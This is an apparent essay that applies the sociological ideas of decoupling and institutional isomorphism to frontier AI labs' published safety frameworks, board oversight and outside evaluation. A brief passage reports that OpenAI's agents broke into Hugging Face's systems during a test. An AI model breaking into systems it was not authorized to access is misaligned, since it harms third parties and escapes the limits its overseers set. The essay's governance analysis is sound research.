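# Decoupling and Institutional Isomorphism in AI Labs' Formal Safety Structures

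## What AI labs' safety structures are and how alike they look

In the sociology of organizations, institutional isomorphism is the process by which organizations in one field become similar in form. Decoupling is a lasting separation between an organization's official structure and its daily work, or between that work and its stated goal. Both concepts bear on frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. These companies have published safety policies, set up safety teams, given their boards a role in safety and brought in outside reviewers, and these arrangements look much alike across companies. Outsiders can read about the arrangements far more easily than they can watch the work behind them.

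An organization's formal structure consists of its official offices, teams, policies and procedures, as written down. Its practice is what its people do day to day. In a school, the curriculum and timetable are part of the formal structure, and what a teacher does in class is practice. The two may match closely or hardly at all, and a parent cannot tell which from reading the curriculum. Either way, the curriculum gives the school legitimacy, which means that those the school depends on accept it as proper and responsible. Parents and education officials would distrust a school that had no curriculum, however good its lessons were.

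An organizational field is the set of organizations that make up one area of activity. A school's field includes other schools, the education ministry, inspectors and teacher-training colleges. A frontier lab's field includes its competitors, regulators, funders, outside evaluators and professional bodies.

### The four kinds of structure

A safety framework is a lab's published policy on how it will test its models for severe risks and what it will do about them. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework. These frameworks are meant to settle a lab's response before anyone has a finished model and a launch date to defend.

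The internal safety team does the work that the framework describes by running the tests, building protections and writing up the results for whoever decides on release. Outsiders can struggle to establish whether such a team even exists. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says that the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a nonprofit's twice-yearly grading of AI companies, found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI.

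The board of directors, or one of its committees, has the task of overseeing the executives, who are responsible for revenue and launch dates as well as safety. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff makes recommendations, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decisions. Bodies with similar names have quite different powers at other labs.

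Outside evaluators test a lab's models or examine the lab's own tests, and outside auditors check whether the lab did what its policy requires. Both depend on the access the lab grants. OpenAI says it will bring in third parties to test capabilities if it deems that a release warrants deeper testing, but only "when available and feasible". According to *Who Can Say No?* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in September 2026 and committed the company to giving outside evaluators permanent employee-level access.

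### How a safety framework works

A typical framework has five parts. The company names a risk category, such as cyberattacks, and sets a capability threshold within it, the level of model ability at which stronger safeguards become necessary. Evaluations measure how close a model is to that threshold. The framework also specifies the safeguards each threshold requires and a condition for halting if those safeguards are not ready. Together these parts form a chain of if-then rules, and OpenAI has now gone through the whole chain for one of its thresholds.

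OpenAI tracks three categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. To be tracked, a category must plausibly lead to severe harm, which the company defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Each category has two thresholds, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if, without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, critical real-world systems and build working exploits for them. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal.

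OpenAI's evaluation starts with automated tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses, to approximate the most an attacker could get out of it. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group in a Capabilities Report. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for a deeper study with human experts. A second document, the Safeguards Report, sets out each way the harm could come about and the protection against it. Safeguards must be in place before release for a High model, and during development as well for a Critical one. OpenAI is to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. When the company wrote this in April 2025, it had no model at that level and had not yet specified the standard.

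Sixteen months later, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for a model named Astra. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models and a hold on its largest planned training run. The threshold alone does not explain the two-week pause, which came after OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test.

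On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its Astra model was Critical. Astra had scored 100% on a benchmark for turning known flaws into exploits. In expert-led tests, it had also found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and chained them together to run commands on the host machine. OpenAI judged its new safeguards sufficient: training that raised the refusal rate on attempts to extract forbidden cyber help to 91.5%, from 59% for the previous model; monitoring that can stop unauthorized actions; and restricted access to the most advanced cyber functions. It had already restarted the large training run on 28 August, and it released the model on 3 September, as its *Safety overview* (2026) records.

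By OpenAI's own account, events followed the written sequence fairly closely. But OpenAI alone ran the evaluation, set the Critical standard and found that it had met that standard. Smaller-scale training continued under stricter controls while the larger runs waited, and the requirement to halt ends once the company has specified adequate safeguards. An outsider therefore cannot easily tell whether OpenAI halted development in the sense its own text requires.

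### How alike the frameworks are

The best-known comparison is METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (updated December 2025). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, so it is describing a form it helped create. It found twelve published frameworks and nine elements that recur in them.

| Element | What it covers | Frameworks that include it (of 12) |
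|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Levels of ability that call for new protections | 9 |
| Model weight security | Protecting the trained model from theft | 11 |
| Deployment mitigations | Preventing misuse of a model in use | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | When to hold back a release | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | When to stop building the model | 8 |
| Full capability elicitation | Tests that do not underestimate the model | 7 |
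| Timing and frequency of evaluations | When and how often to test | 9 |
| Accountability | Internal and external oversight | 12 |
| Updating the policy | Periodic revision | 12 |

Six companies have all nine elements: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42, a technology group from the United Arab Emirates. Cohere, a Canadian developer, has the fewest, with four. The companies also cover similar risks, most often biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lists the "core components of such Frameworks", as one would for an established type of document.

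A count of this kind makes the policies look more alike, because a single sentence on oversight and a detailed procedure both count as "accountability". METR itself warns that each policy is unique and that some differ substantially. For example, Cohere's and NVIDIA's policies address unlawful discrimination as well as more catastrophic risks.

SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, applied a harder test to the frameworks of the same twelve companies. Its paper, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), scores each framework on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall under four equally weighted headings, one of which is governance. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it does not mention, 25% for partial treatment, 50% for moderate treatment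 and 100% for exemplary treatment. Firm commitments such as "we will" score higher than tentative ones such as "we may consider". One researcher first scored the governance criteria and another scored the rest, then two more reviewed all 780 scores.

| Heading | Lowest | Median | Highest | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 7% | 16% | 32% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 5% | 17% | 28% | 39% |
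| Treating risks | 5% | 21% | 41% | 54% |
| Governing the process | 7% | 20% | 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 8% | 18% | 34% | 54% |

The peer ceiling is the score a hypothetical company would get if it adopted, for each criterion, the best provision any of the twelve companies has written. Anthropic came first overall with 34%, one point ahead of OpenAI, and Cohere came last. The scores are low partly because of the standard used, which Stelling and colleagues call aspirational. They are comparing a young industry with others that have had decades to develop their methods.

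The ceiling is the more useful number for judging how alike the twelve texts are. If they were copies of one another, the ceiling would equal the median. It is three times as high, so the strong provisions are spread across the companies and no company has them all. Part of that gap may be an artefact, because taking the highest of twelve scores 65 times also picks up scores that were too generous.

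The gap is widest in governance, at 55 points. All twelve frameworks have what METR counts as accountability, yet the median score for having an executive risk officer is 0%. Only Anthropic, which scores 75%, documents such a post in detail, its Responsible Scaling Officer. Seven of the twelve companies, including OpenAI and Meta, score 0% on internal audit, and the highest score is Microsoft's 50%. Ten of the twelve score at least 50% for their rules on deciding whether a model goes ahead. Most companies have therefore documented how they make a release decision, but few have specified who other than the decision-makers will check it. Stelling and colleagues point out that banks and nuclear operators have long had risk officers and internal auditors, so AI companies could borrow these arrangements. Their ranking of G42's framework, third overall and second on governance, calls for some caution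 because SaferAI helped to write that framework.

Both comparisons cover only companies that have published a framework. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one, and four more joined later, but Stelling and colleagues name six signatories that had not done so, including the French company Mistral AI. By July 2026, Future of Life Institute reviewers still found no published framework at the Chinese companies Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, and they urged Mistral to publish one.

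Several companies have since revised the texts that both comparisons describe. According to METR's policy list, Anthropic's framework went from version 2.2 to version 3.0 in February 2026 and has since reached version 3.4. Version 3 dropped the company's promise to pause regardless of what its competitors do. Google DeepMind issued version 3.1 of its framework on 17 April, adding an earlier tier of thresholds and a section on governance. A researcher at GovAI, an AI governance institute, objects in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* that the section does not specify who can block a release. The researcher also notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a second, separate framework to satisfy new laws in California and the European Union.

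The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally. METR counted eight frameworks with conditions for halting development, but those conditions may now be less firm than the count suggests.

A more basic limit of every figure in both tables is that Stelling and colleagues scored documents, not conduct. They acknowledge that this would underrate a company with careful habits and a thin policy, and overrate one that ignores its impressive policy. They could not tell such companies apart without independent audits. They also found that 16 of the 65 top scores belonged to companies outside the leading five developers. One explanation they offer is that these companies face less pressure to carry out what they publish, so they can make ambitious promises more easily.

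There is little direct evidence about whether labs implement their safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) rated the frameworks of Anthropic and xAI "substantially implemented", based on companies' answers to a survey. It described the extent of implementation at Google DeepMind and Meta as unclear. Eight months later, the institute's reviewers could find no procedure at xAI linking a crossed threshold to a release decision.

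Twelve companies with different products, owners and home countries have thus written safety policies with much the same structure, though they fill it in unevenly. They may have found the same answer to the same problem, copied one another, or responded to the same regulators and critics. Whatever the reason, it is still unclear how much the policies reveal about what staff do when a model nears a threshold and a launch date is close.

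## Decoupling, or structure kept apart from work

Until the 1970s, most theories of organization held that formal structures such as departments, rules and reporting lines existed because they helped coordinate work. But field researchers kept finding organizations in which staff broke the rules, nobody carried out decisions and inspections were too vague to control anything. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, the sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) gave the founding account of decoupling, which explains why organizations keep building elaborate structures that do so little to steer the work. They offered it as a theory for others to test, with schools and hospitals among their main examples.

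### From myth to structure

The argument begins with institutional myths. These are widely shared beliefs that a certain structure is the rational way to reach a goal, and people hold them without checking whether the structure works. Such a belief may be true. A personnel department may find better recruits, but investors, courts and job applicants expect a large company to have one whether or not it does. Laws, professions and public opinion uphold these beliefs, so a single organization cannot easily opt out.

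Meyer and Rowan's Proposition 1 is that organizations form and grow by taking such beliefs into their structure. Companies opened personnel departments once psychologists had a theory of personnel selection and a way to certify specialists in it. Similarly, they set up safety departments, rules and programmes as laws, unions and public opinion came to treat safety as a job for specialists. Even a No Smoking sign counts as structure in this sense. A company needs the sign whether or not anyone enforces it, because without one it risks being accused of negligence.

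Under Proposition 3, organizations with the expected structures gain legitimacy, attract more resources and are more likely to survive, whether or not the structures improve the work. A company's economic forecasts may reassure investors even if no one reads them. If the plan fails, managers can point to the forecasts to show that they acted prudently.

But the expected structure can also interfere with the work. Its rules are general, so they don't fit every case. A government curriculum may not suit a particular class, and a standard treatment may make little sense for a particular patient. Rules from different sources also contradict one another. In schools, for example, everyone from the national government to the individual teacher may claim to decide what is taught. An organization would work badly if it enforced all its rules, but it would lose its support if it dropped them.

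Meyer and Rowan reject four ways of handling a conflict between institutional rules and the organization's work. An organization that defies the rules loses support and may be unable to prove that it is efficient without them. If it obeys them to the letter and cuts itself off from the outside world, it soon cannot function. Admitting that the structure does not fit the work destroys the organization's legitimacy, and promising reform concedes that the present structure is no good. The stable solution is to keep the structure but let the work proceed independently of it. Proposition 4 states that such organizations separate their structures from their activities, and the parts of the structure from each other, because close control would lead to conflict and loss of legitimacy.

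Meyer and Rowan link isomorphism to decoupling by predicting that organizations in an industry "tend to be similar in formal structure" but "may show much diversity in actual practice". In their account, shared myths shape the structures, while local circumstances shape the work. AI companies' safety frameworks are similar, which fits the theory, but they would also be similar if the companies had all adopted the same good solution, so similarity alone is not evidence of decoupling. Researchers have done little to test the two parts of the prediction together. *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling* (Boxenbaum and Jonsson, 2017) reviewed four decades of research and found that most of it studies either how organizations become alike or how they decouple.

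### How the gap stays open

Meyer and Rowan describe several devices that keep a gap between rules and work from causing trouble once somebody notices it.

One is delegation to professionals, in which managers hire people with the right credentials and then trust them to do the work. In a school, the teacher's certificate takes the place of supervision, and the teacher largely decides what happens in the classroom.

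Vague goals also help keep structure apart from work. Hospitals commit to treating patients, which they can always do, rather than to curing them. Schools aim to produce students, whether or not those students have learned anything. Organizations also avoid collecting data on their results. Hospitals try to ignore their cure rates, and schools play down measures of achievement. Without those figures, it is hard to show that the official structure is failing.

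Inspections continue but become ceremonial. An inspector who checks that a school has certified teachers and an approved timetable can pass the school without learning how well anyone teaches. A closer inspection would imply distrust and might uncover failures. According to Meyer and Rowan, accrediting agencies, trustees and governments also often prefer to accept credentials and vague goals at face value, because this is steadier and more certain than relying on inspection.

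All these devices rest on what they call the logic of confidence and good faith, the working assumption that everyone else is doing their job properly. The head assumes that the teachers are teaching, and the parents assume that the head would know if they were not. People maintain this assumption by staying out of one another's way, being discreet and overlooking oddities. Where the formal rules cannot coordinate the work, colleagues do it informally, so getting on with people becomes a valuable skill.

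Proposition 5 adds that the more an organization's structure comes from institutional myths, the more elaborately the organization displays confidence and satisfaction. A later study by Fiss and Zajac, as described by Boxenbaum and Jonsson, similarly found that the companies that proclaimed a strategic change most fervently were those that had not carried it out.

Decoupling need not involve fraud, and Meyer and Rowan call the confidence that decoupled organizations generate "in no way fraudulent". Staff who believe in the organization commit themselves to making things work behind the scenes, which may be the best way to get good work from people whose official rules do not fit the job. For example, a doctor may serve a patient better by quietly departing from an unsuitable protocol. Meyer and Rowan take no position on whether decoupled organizations are good or bad for society overall.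 But Boxenbaum and Jonsson point out that decoupling works only while people trust that the organization does what it says, and that close inspection can expose it as a fraud.

The school example is dated. *Loose and Tight Coupling in Educational Organizations* (Hautala, Helander and Korhonen, 2018) reviews 32 articles and describes a shift towards tighter administrative control of teachers and growing demands for accountability. Rowan himself argued in 2002 that education systems had become far more bureaucratic since the 1970s. An organization's degree of decoupling can evidently change when outsiders start asking for results.

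### A test on share buybacks

Decoupling is easier to measure in share buybacks than in schools, where few records show both what the rules require and what teachers do. A company's board approves a plan to buy back a stated number of the company's shares. The plan sets no exact date, so management can buy all of them, a few or none.

Investors tend to welcome a buyback announcement as a sign that managers have faith in the company or will return spare cash to its owners. Kellogg Insight's *(When and How) Do Markets Learn?* (2008) describes research showing that the market's reaction turned from negative to positive in the mid-1980s, as beliefs about good corporate practice changed and the buyback programme became an institutional myth.

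Westphal and Zajac (2001), in *Decoupling Policy from Practice*, followed 412 large and medium-sized American companies from 1985 to 1991. The companies adopted 544 share buyback programmes between September 1986 and December 1990, compared with 148 in the previous five years. For each of the five years after a company adopted a programme, Westphal and Zajac divided the number of shares it bought back by the number available to buy under the plan. The ratio averaged 9% a year, and a lower ratio meant greater decoupling.

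They expected chief executives to prefer announcing a buyback to carrying one out, because unspent cash stays under their control. To test this, they built an index of the chief executive's power over the board that combined the chief executive's tenure relative to the directors', the share of directors who had joined under that chief executive, whether the chief executive also chaired the board, and how much stock the directors owned. They also recorded whether a company shared directors with others that had left their own programmes unfulfilled. Because companies choose whether to adopt a programme, the statistical model first estimated that choice and then corrected for it.

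Companies with more powerful chief executives did buy back less stock, as did companies that shared directors with firms that had decoupled. The combination of the two had an additional effect. Companies that had previously adopted executive incentive plans without granting the shares also bought back less stock.

Most of these effects are small. An increase of one standard deviation in the chief executive's power goes with a fall of about 0.4 percentage points in the yearly ratio. The effect of shared directors is larger. The ratio was 2 points lower when the connected firms had bought none of the shares they announced than when they had bought them all. Companies with more pension funds and other large investors bought less, even though such investors might be expected to insist that companies keep their word. This association fades in the fullest version of the model.

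It is harder to say how common the decoupling was. *Actual Share Reacquisitions in Open-Market Repurchase Programs* (1998) covers 450 programmes from 1981 to 1990 and reports that firms bought, on average, 74% to 82% of their target within three years. At 9% a year, a company would buy about a quarter of its target in that time. The samples and measures differ, but the gap is large. Firms in the 1998 study also bought more when their share price had done badly and when they had more cash, which suggests ordinary financial judgement.

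Westphal and Zajac controlled for share returns and cash flow, and argued that surprises such as a lawsuit or a price war were unlikely to correlate with the chief executive's power across hundreds of firms. This is a fair defence of the overall pattern, but it cannot establish that any particular unfinished programme was for show.

Westphal and Zajac (1998), in *Symbolic Management of Stockholders*, used ten years of data on more than 400 corporations and found that the stock market rewarded companies for adopting executive incentive plans even if they did not carry them out, which is the reward Proposition 3 predicts. Adopting a plan for show also made more substantial reforms less likely.

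The other study concerns missing data. From January 2004, the American securities regulator required companies to disclose how many of their own shares they had bought each quarter. *The Effect of Enhanced Disclosure on Open Market Stock Repurchases* (Simkovic, 2007) tracked 365 buyback programmes from that year and found that companies had become more likely to complete their programmes, and did so faster. Other conditions may have changed at the same time, so the disclosure rule may not be the only cause.

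### Whether the theory fits AI labs

Meyer and Rowan expect some organizations to decouple more than others, and they place organizations on a range. At one end are producers whose output customers can easily evaluate, so efficiency decides who succeeds. At the other are organizations that succeed by conforming to what society expects, because their output is hard to appraise. For example, buyers and governments can inspect and reject a car more easily than they can discredit a high school graduate.

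A frontier lab seems to belong at both ends. Customers soon find out whether a model writes working code and can switch to a competitor if it does not. Success at preventing a catastrophe is much harder to observe. A year without one could mean that the safeguards worked, that the models were never dangerous enough to need them, or that the lab was lucky. This suggests applying the theory to a lab's efforts to prevent catastrophe and using ordinary economics to explain its commercial products.

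There is a good case for applying the idea of decoupling to AI labs' safety structures. Meyer and Rowan themselves list safety departments among the units that organizations value by outside standards, whether or not the units contribute measurably to output. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with an economic model. Companies in the model settle on producing visible signals of responsibility when these cost less than real mitigation and enforcement depends on evidence that outsiders can verify. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) and *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) both use decoupling to describe the difficulties AI ethics staff at technology companies face in connecting their employers' principles with products. However, the work of ethics staff differs from catastrophe prevention, so the theory may not fit the latter as well.

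Safety and commercial work do not divide neatly into ceremonial and technical. Some safety work has measurable results, such as the refusal rate that OpenAI reported for Astra, which outsiders with access could try to reproduce. Training a model to refuse also changes the product that customers use, so commercial pressure affects safety work. The commercial side has ceremonies too. Meyer and Rowan count research and development units among those whose output is hard to appraise, and they hold that all organizations face both kinds of demand to some extent.

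It is also doubtful that safety frameworks are institutional myths yet, since people take such myths for granted. Anthropic published the first framework only in September 2023, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) recounts, and critics have argued over the contents of such documents ever since. A lab that skips a test to beat a rival to market may simply be responding to financial incentives, which we can explain without a theory of myths.

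*Beyond the principle-practice gap* (2026) makes a more radical objection, rejecting the idea of a gap between policy and practice. It argues that people work out what responsible action means as they go, rather than starting with stable principles and carrying them out well or badly. This seems right for a principle such as fairness. The argument is weaker for a rule that a lab must finish a certain test before release, since anyone with the dates can tell whether the lab followed it. Safety frameworks contain both kinds of provision. OpenAI, for example, promised in 2025 to meet a Critical standard that it had not yet written.

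On balance, the theory is most useful for the parts of safety work that aim to prevent rare and severe harms, where it provides a hypothesis to check against each lab's conduct. Where outsiders can measure results, they should look at the results. Meyer and Rowan warn that an organization's place on their range can shift because it depends on how society defines the organization's output. In their account, American schools drifted away from the measurable end. Auditors could push labs towards that end if the audits are more than ceremony. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives the example of a company that claims only to have thought about safety before a release. Verifying such a claim is of little use, so the paper recommends that auditors also hold companies to outside standards.

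### A working test for decoupling

Critics can easily call any disappointing conduct decoupling, so it helps to have a stricter test. Meyer and Rowan give no checklist, but their account implies four conditions:

1. The organization has adopted a formal structure, such as a written rule, a post or a committee.
2. It did so at least partly for legitimacy, to satisfy people on whom it depends.
3. Its practice departs from that structure.
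4. The gap lasts while the organization keeps the structure in place.

The legitimacy condition concerns why the organization adopted the structure. It does not require that anyone intended the gap, and staff may sincerely believe that the structure is a good idea. How long a gap must last depends on how often the rule applies, so for a rule about releases, a gap across several releases is better evidence than a gap of several months. The test covers policies that an organization does not carry out. It does not cover means-ends decoupling, in which an organization carries out a policy faithfully but the policy achieves little.

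Publishing a policy is not suspicious in itself. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), a study of product managers who work with generative AI, likewise distinguishes "ethics washing" from genuine action by the failure to turn principles into regular practice.

Three hypothetical labs, Alder, Birch and Cedar, have each published the same rule, which requires outside experts to test every new model for biological risks before release. They did so partly to satisfy governments that had asked for such a rule.

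Alder releases six models in two years. Each time, the contracts with the experts take too long, Alder keeps the launch date, and the tests begin after release. The rule stays on the website. Release managers assume that the safety team is handling the tests, and the safety team assumes that the managers would wait if the tests mattered. Alder meets all four conditions even though nobody there has lied.

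Suppose Alder's head of policy, who knows the dates, now tells a regulator that every test came before release. That would be a lie in addition to the decoupling, and Alder would be just as decoupled if the answer were honest. Securities law makes a similar distinction for buybacks. According to Baker, Veit and Powell, in *Stock Repurchases And False Signals*, it is illegal for a firm to deliberately announce that it will buy more shares than it expects to. Some firms buy fewer than they announced, or none, but that alone does not prove they lied.

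Birch is loosely coupled. Its product teams hire different experts, who use different methods and work to different schedules, but each team postpones a release when its experts find a problem, and every team starts testing for cyberattacks when Birch adds them to the rule. Karl Weick, the organizational psychologist who popularized the term "loose coupling", used it for parts of an organization that stay connected but keep some independence. Weick (1988) noted in *Loose Coupling* that researchers had moved away from equating looseness with ineffectiveness. In a formula he wrote with Douglas Orton, which the management blog Leading Sapiens (2024) quotes, distinct parts are loosely coupled if they respond to each other and decoupled if they do not.

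One week, a Birch team misreads the rule and releases a model without testing it. A colleague notices, the team withdraws the model, and the experts test it before the team releases it again. Birch has broken its rule, perhaps seriously, but the gap between its rule and its practice did not last. If the same thing happened at the next three releases, it would be hard to call it a single breach.

Cedar follows the rule for two years, and the outside experts find nothing its own staff missed. It announces that it will test the next model itself, publishes its reasons and removes the rule. Critics may think the new policy is worse, and they may be right, but Cedar's practice has matched its policy throughout. If Cedar had ignored the rule for those two years and then removed it, the removal would have ended the decoupling, but its policy and practice would still have been decoupled for two years.

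## Isomorphism and the spread of safety frameworks

A critic who calls a lab's safety framework decoupled has to show that the lab adopted it at least partly for legitimacy. The order in which companies adopted frameworks, the demands they faced, and the examples available to them at the time are better evidence of this than a framework's text, which is seldom conclusive.

### Why a maturing field grows alike

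In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983, reprinted 2000), the sociologists DiMaggio and Powell asked why organizations are so similar. They took the image of the cage from Max Weber, who had traced the spread of bureaucracy mainly to the modern state and the market economy. They argued that by the late twentieth century competition mattered less, and the state and the professions had become the main force behind that spread.

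Organizations in a new field differ because nobody yet knows what works. As the field matures, they learn about one another, answer to the same regulators and hire people with the same training. Managers try to improve their own organizations by borrowing what seems to have worked elsewhere, and together these reforms make the organizations more alike. Early adopters of a practice want better results, but once it has spread far enough, organizations adopt it because others expect a respectable organization to have it.

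*The Iron Cage Revisited* separates this institutional isomorphism from competitive isomorphism, in which organizations become alike because the market weeds out less efficient forms. In a lecture with the same title, Powell (2023) said fierce competition that rewards performance is enough to make organizations in the same niche similar. Without such competition, he said, organizations in a well-structured field may still grow alike if they share a regulator, if success is ambiguous or unpredictable, or if professions are active among them.

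Competition may explain why AI labs' products look alike, but it is a poor explanation for their safety policies. The labs compete fiercely over models, but the market has not driven out companies for lacking a safety framework. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral have all stayed in business without publishing one.

Coercive pressure, one of the three institutional pressures, consists of demands from those with power over an organization. Laws impose such demands, and Boxenbaum and Jonsson also count customers who buy only from suppliers with a certain quality certificate. DiMaggio and Powell expected an organization to become more like those it depends on, especially if it has few other sources for what it needs. They also expected a field to become more uniform if its members rely on the same supporters or deal heavily with the state.

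Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty. Managers who cannot tell which methods lead to which results, or whose goals are unclear, copy organizations that seem successful. Imitation spreads fastest when there are few visible models to copy. Later research reviewed by Boxenbaum and Jonsson found that companies copy similar or prestigious peers, and that practices spread between companies that share board members. Still and Strang studied a bank that tended to imitate the firms from which it had recruited executives.

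Normative pressure comes from shared professional standards. People who took the same courses and belong to the same associations tend to consider the same arrangements proper, and they carry that view from job to job. DiMaggio and Powell predicted that this pressure would be stronger where organizations choose managers by their academic credentials.

Several of these conditions hold for AI labs. Nobody knows how well a given safeguard would prevent a catastrophe, and "severe risk" is not a precise goal. In the autumn of 2023, labs had one published framework to copy. They also depend on a small number of investors, cloud companies and chip suppliers, though there is little sign that these have demanded safety frameworks. The professional condition holds only in part. AI safety work requires no licence or standard degree, but its specialists form a small community and many have worked for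 more than one lab.

In his lecture, Powell gives the objections he would raise if he were reviewing the 1983 article today. One is that coercive isomorphism sounds a lot like resource dependence, the idea that organizations do what those who control their resources demand. He also suggests two more mechanisms: proselytizing, in which someone champions an idea, and convening, in which someone brings organizations together and sets the agenda. Both are important in the history of safety frameworks.

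### Telling pressure from good sense

Diffusion, the spread of a practice from one organization to another, can result in isomorphism. According to Boxenbaum and Jonsson, many researchers reversed this relationship and treated isomorphism as the cause. They also found that few studies test whether organizations converge, and that the results are mixed. One study of American education found that school administrations were becoming more alike, more so at the higher levels than close to the classroom, while another found that college programmes had become more varied.

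How alike organizations appear also depends on how researchers measure likeness. Ashworth and colleagues found that most of the British public bodies they studied had complied with expectations, but far fewer had converged on a common practice. Safety frameworks show a similar split between METR's count of shared elements, which measures something close to compliance, and SaferAI's scores, which vary much more. Both are snapshots, so showing that the frameworks are converging would require scoring the 2024 and 2026 versions on the same scale and checking whether the spread had narrowed.

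Even true convergence could happen for practical reasons. Companies with the same problem might each find the same solution, or one might find it and the rest copy it because it works. Tolbert and Zucker (1994), in *Institutional Analyses of Organizations*, argued for the second explanation. Designing a structure from scratch is expensive, and so is adopting one that does not suit the work. An efficient organization therefore watches how the structure works for similar organizations before deciding for itself whether to adopt it, which from outside looks exactly like mimetic isomorphism.

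The same two sociologists had earlier found a way to tell the explanations apart. They followed 167 American cities from 1880 to 1935 as the cities replaced political patronage with civil service procedures, such as hiring by examination. Where a state required the reform, its cities adopted it quickly, regardless of their characteristics. In other states, characteristics such as a city's size and share of immigrants helped predict adoption before about 1915, which suggests that early adopters had particular problems to solve. Later, the same characteristics predicted adoption less and less well, probably because people had come to see a civil service as something any proper city should have.

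The study's evidence for legitimacy is indirect. The measured needs stopped predicting adoption, but late adopters may have had needs that nobody measured. The same test can still be applied to AI companies. If they adopted frameworks because they needed them, the companies with the most dangerous models should have adopted first, and danger should keep predicting adoption. If legitimacy became the main reason, later adoption should track deadlines and peers' adoption more closely than model capabilities.

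### From one policy to twelve

| Date | Step | Pressure it fits best | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes the first framework | Normative | Direct: an outside adviser |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes its first version | Mimetic | Circumstantial: timing |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its first version | Mimetic | Fairly direct: an acknowledged debt |
| May 2024 | Companies sign the Seoul commitments | Mildly coercive | Direct: a written promise with a deadline |
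| Mid-2024 to 2025 | Nine more companies publish frameworks | Mildly coercive | Strong on timing, weaker on motive |
| July 2025 | The EU issues its Code of Practice | Coercive | Direct: a route to legal compliance |
| January 2026 | California's SB 53 takes effect | Coercive | Direct: a legal duty |

Anthropic developed its Responsible Scaling Policy with METR, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* records. METR, then called ARC Evals, was part of the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and had already tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Later that month it published a proposal for similar policies across the whole field. METR had no power over the labs, and there was no earlier framework to imitate, so this step looks most like what Powell calls proselytizing.

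METR still plays this role. In *Published company policies*, its index of the frameworks, METR offers example drafts, which it describes as illustrative only, and invites labs to contact it for advice. Templates from a shared adviser would be a simple explanation for the frameworks' similarity, although METR does not list there which companies have accepted its offer. SaferAI's help with G42's framework is a confirmed case of an outside organization advising a company on its framework.

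The central idea was older than Anthropic's policy. In May 2023, researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and the Alignment Research Center jointly wrote a paper that proposed testing models for dangerous capabilities and acting on the results. People at the three labs therefore shared the basis of the framework before any of the labs had published one. This makes independent discovery unlikely, and it makes plain copying less likely because OpenAI and Google DeepMind did not have to learn the idea from Anthropic's document. The researchers worked for rival employers but agreed on what good practice looks like, which is close to what DiMaggio and Powell meant by a profession.

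OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework three months after Anthropic's policy. Little besides this order suggests imitation. OpenAI used its own scale of risk levels. It had also announced in October that it was preparing such a policy, the same month the British government asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies before its summit at Bletchley Park. OpenAI may have been responding to a rival, a government or its own staff, and the public record does not rule out any of them.

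There is better evidence for Google DeepMind. In the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, published on 17 May 2024, it acknowledged that the wider discussion of "responsible capability scaling" had informed the document. That was the British government's term for policies like Anthropic's. The company was openly building on an existing model, though a company that credits its sources may well have judged the idea on its merits. It published the framework four days before the AI summit in Seoul, so the summit may have determined the date.

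The twenty companies that eventually signed the Seoul summit's Frontier AI Safety Commitments promised to assess the risks of their models, set thresholds for intolerable risk, and explain what they would do if a model reached one. In the extreme case, they would not develop or deploy the model. The commitments thus put the parts of a safety framework in writing as what a responsible company does. The companies were to publish their frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

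The commitments carried no penalty, and the companies probably helped write them. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, suggests that the text reflects weeks of negotiation with the firms. "Coercive" is therefore a strong word for this process. The British and South Korean governments brought the companies together and obtained a public promise from them, which is closer to Powell's convening.

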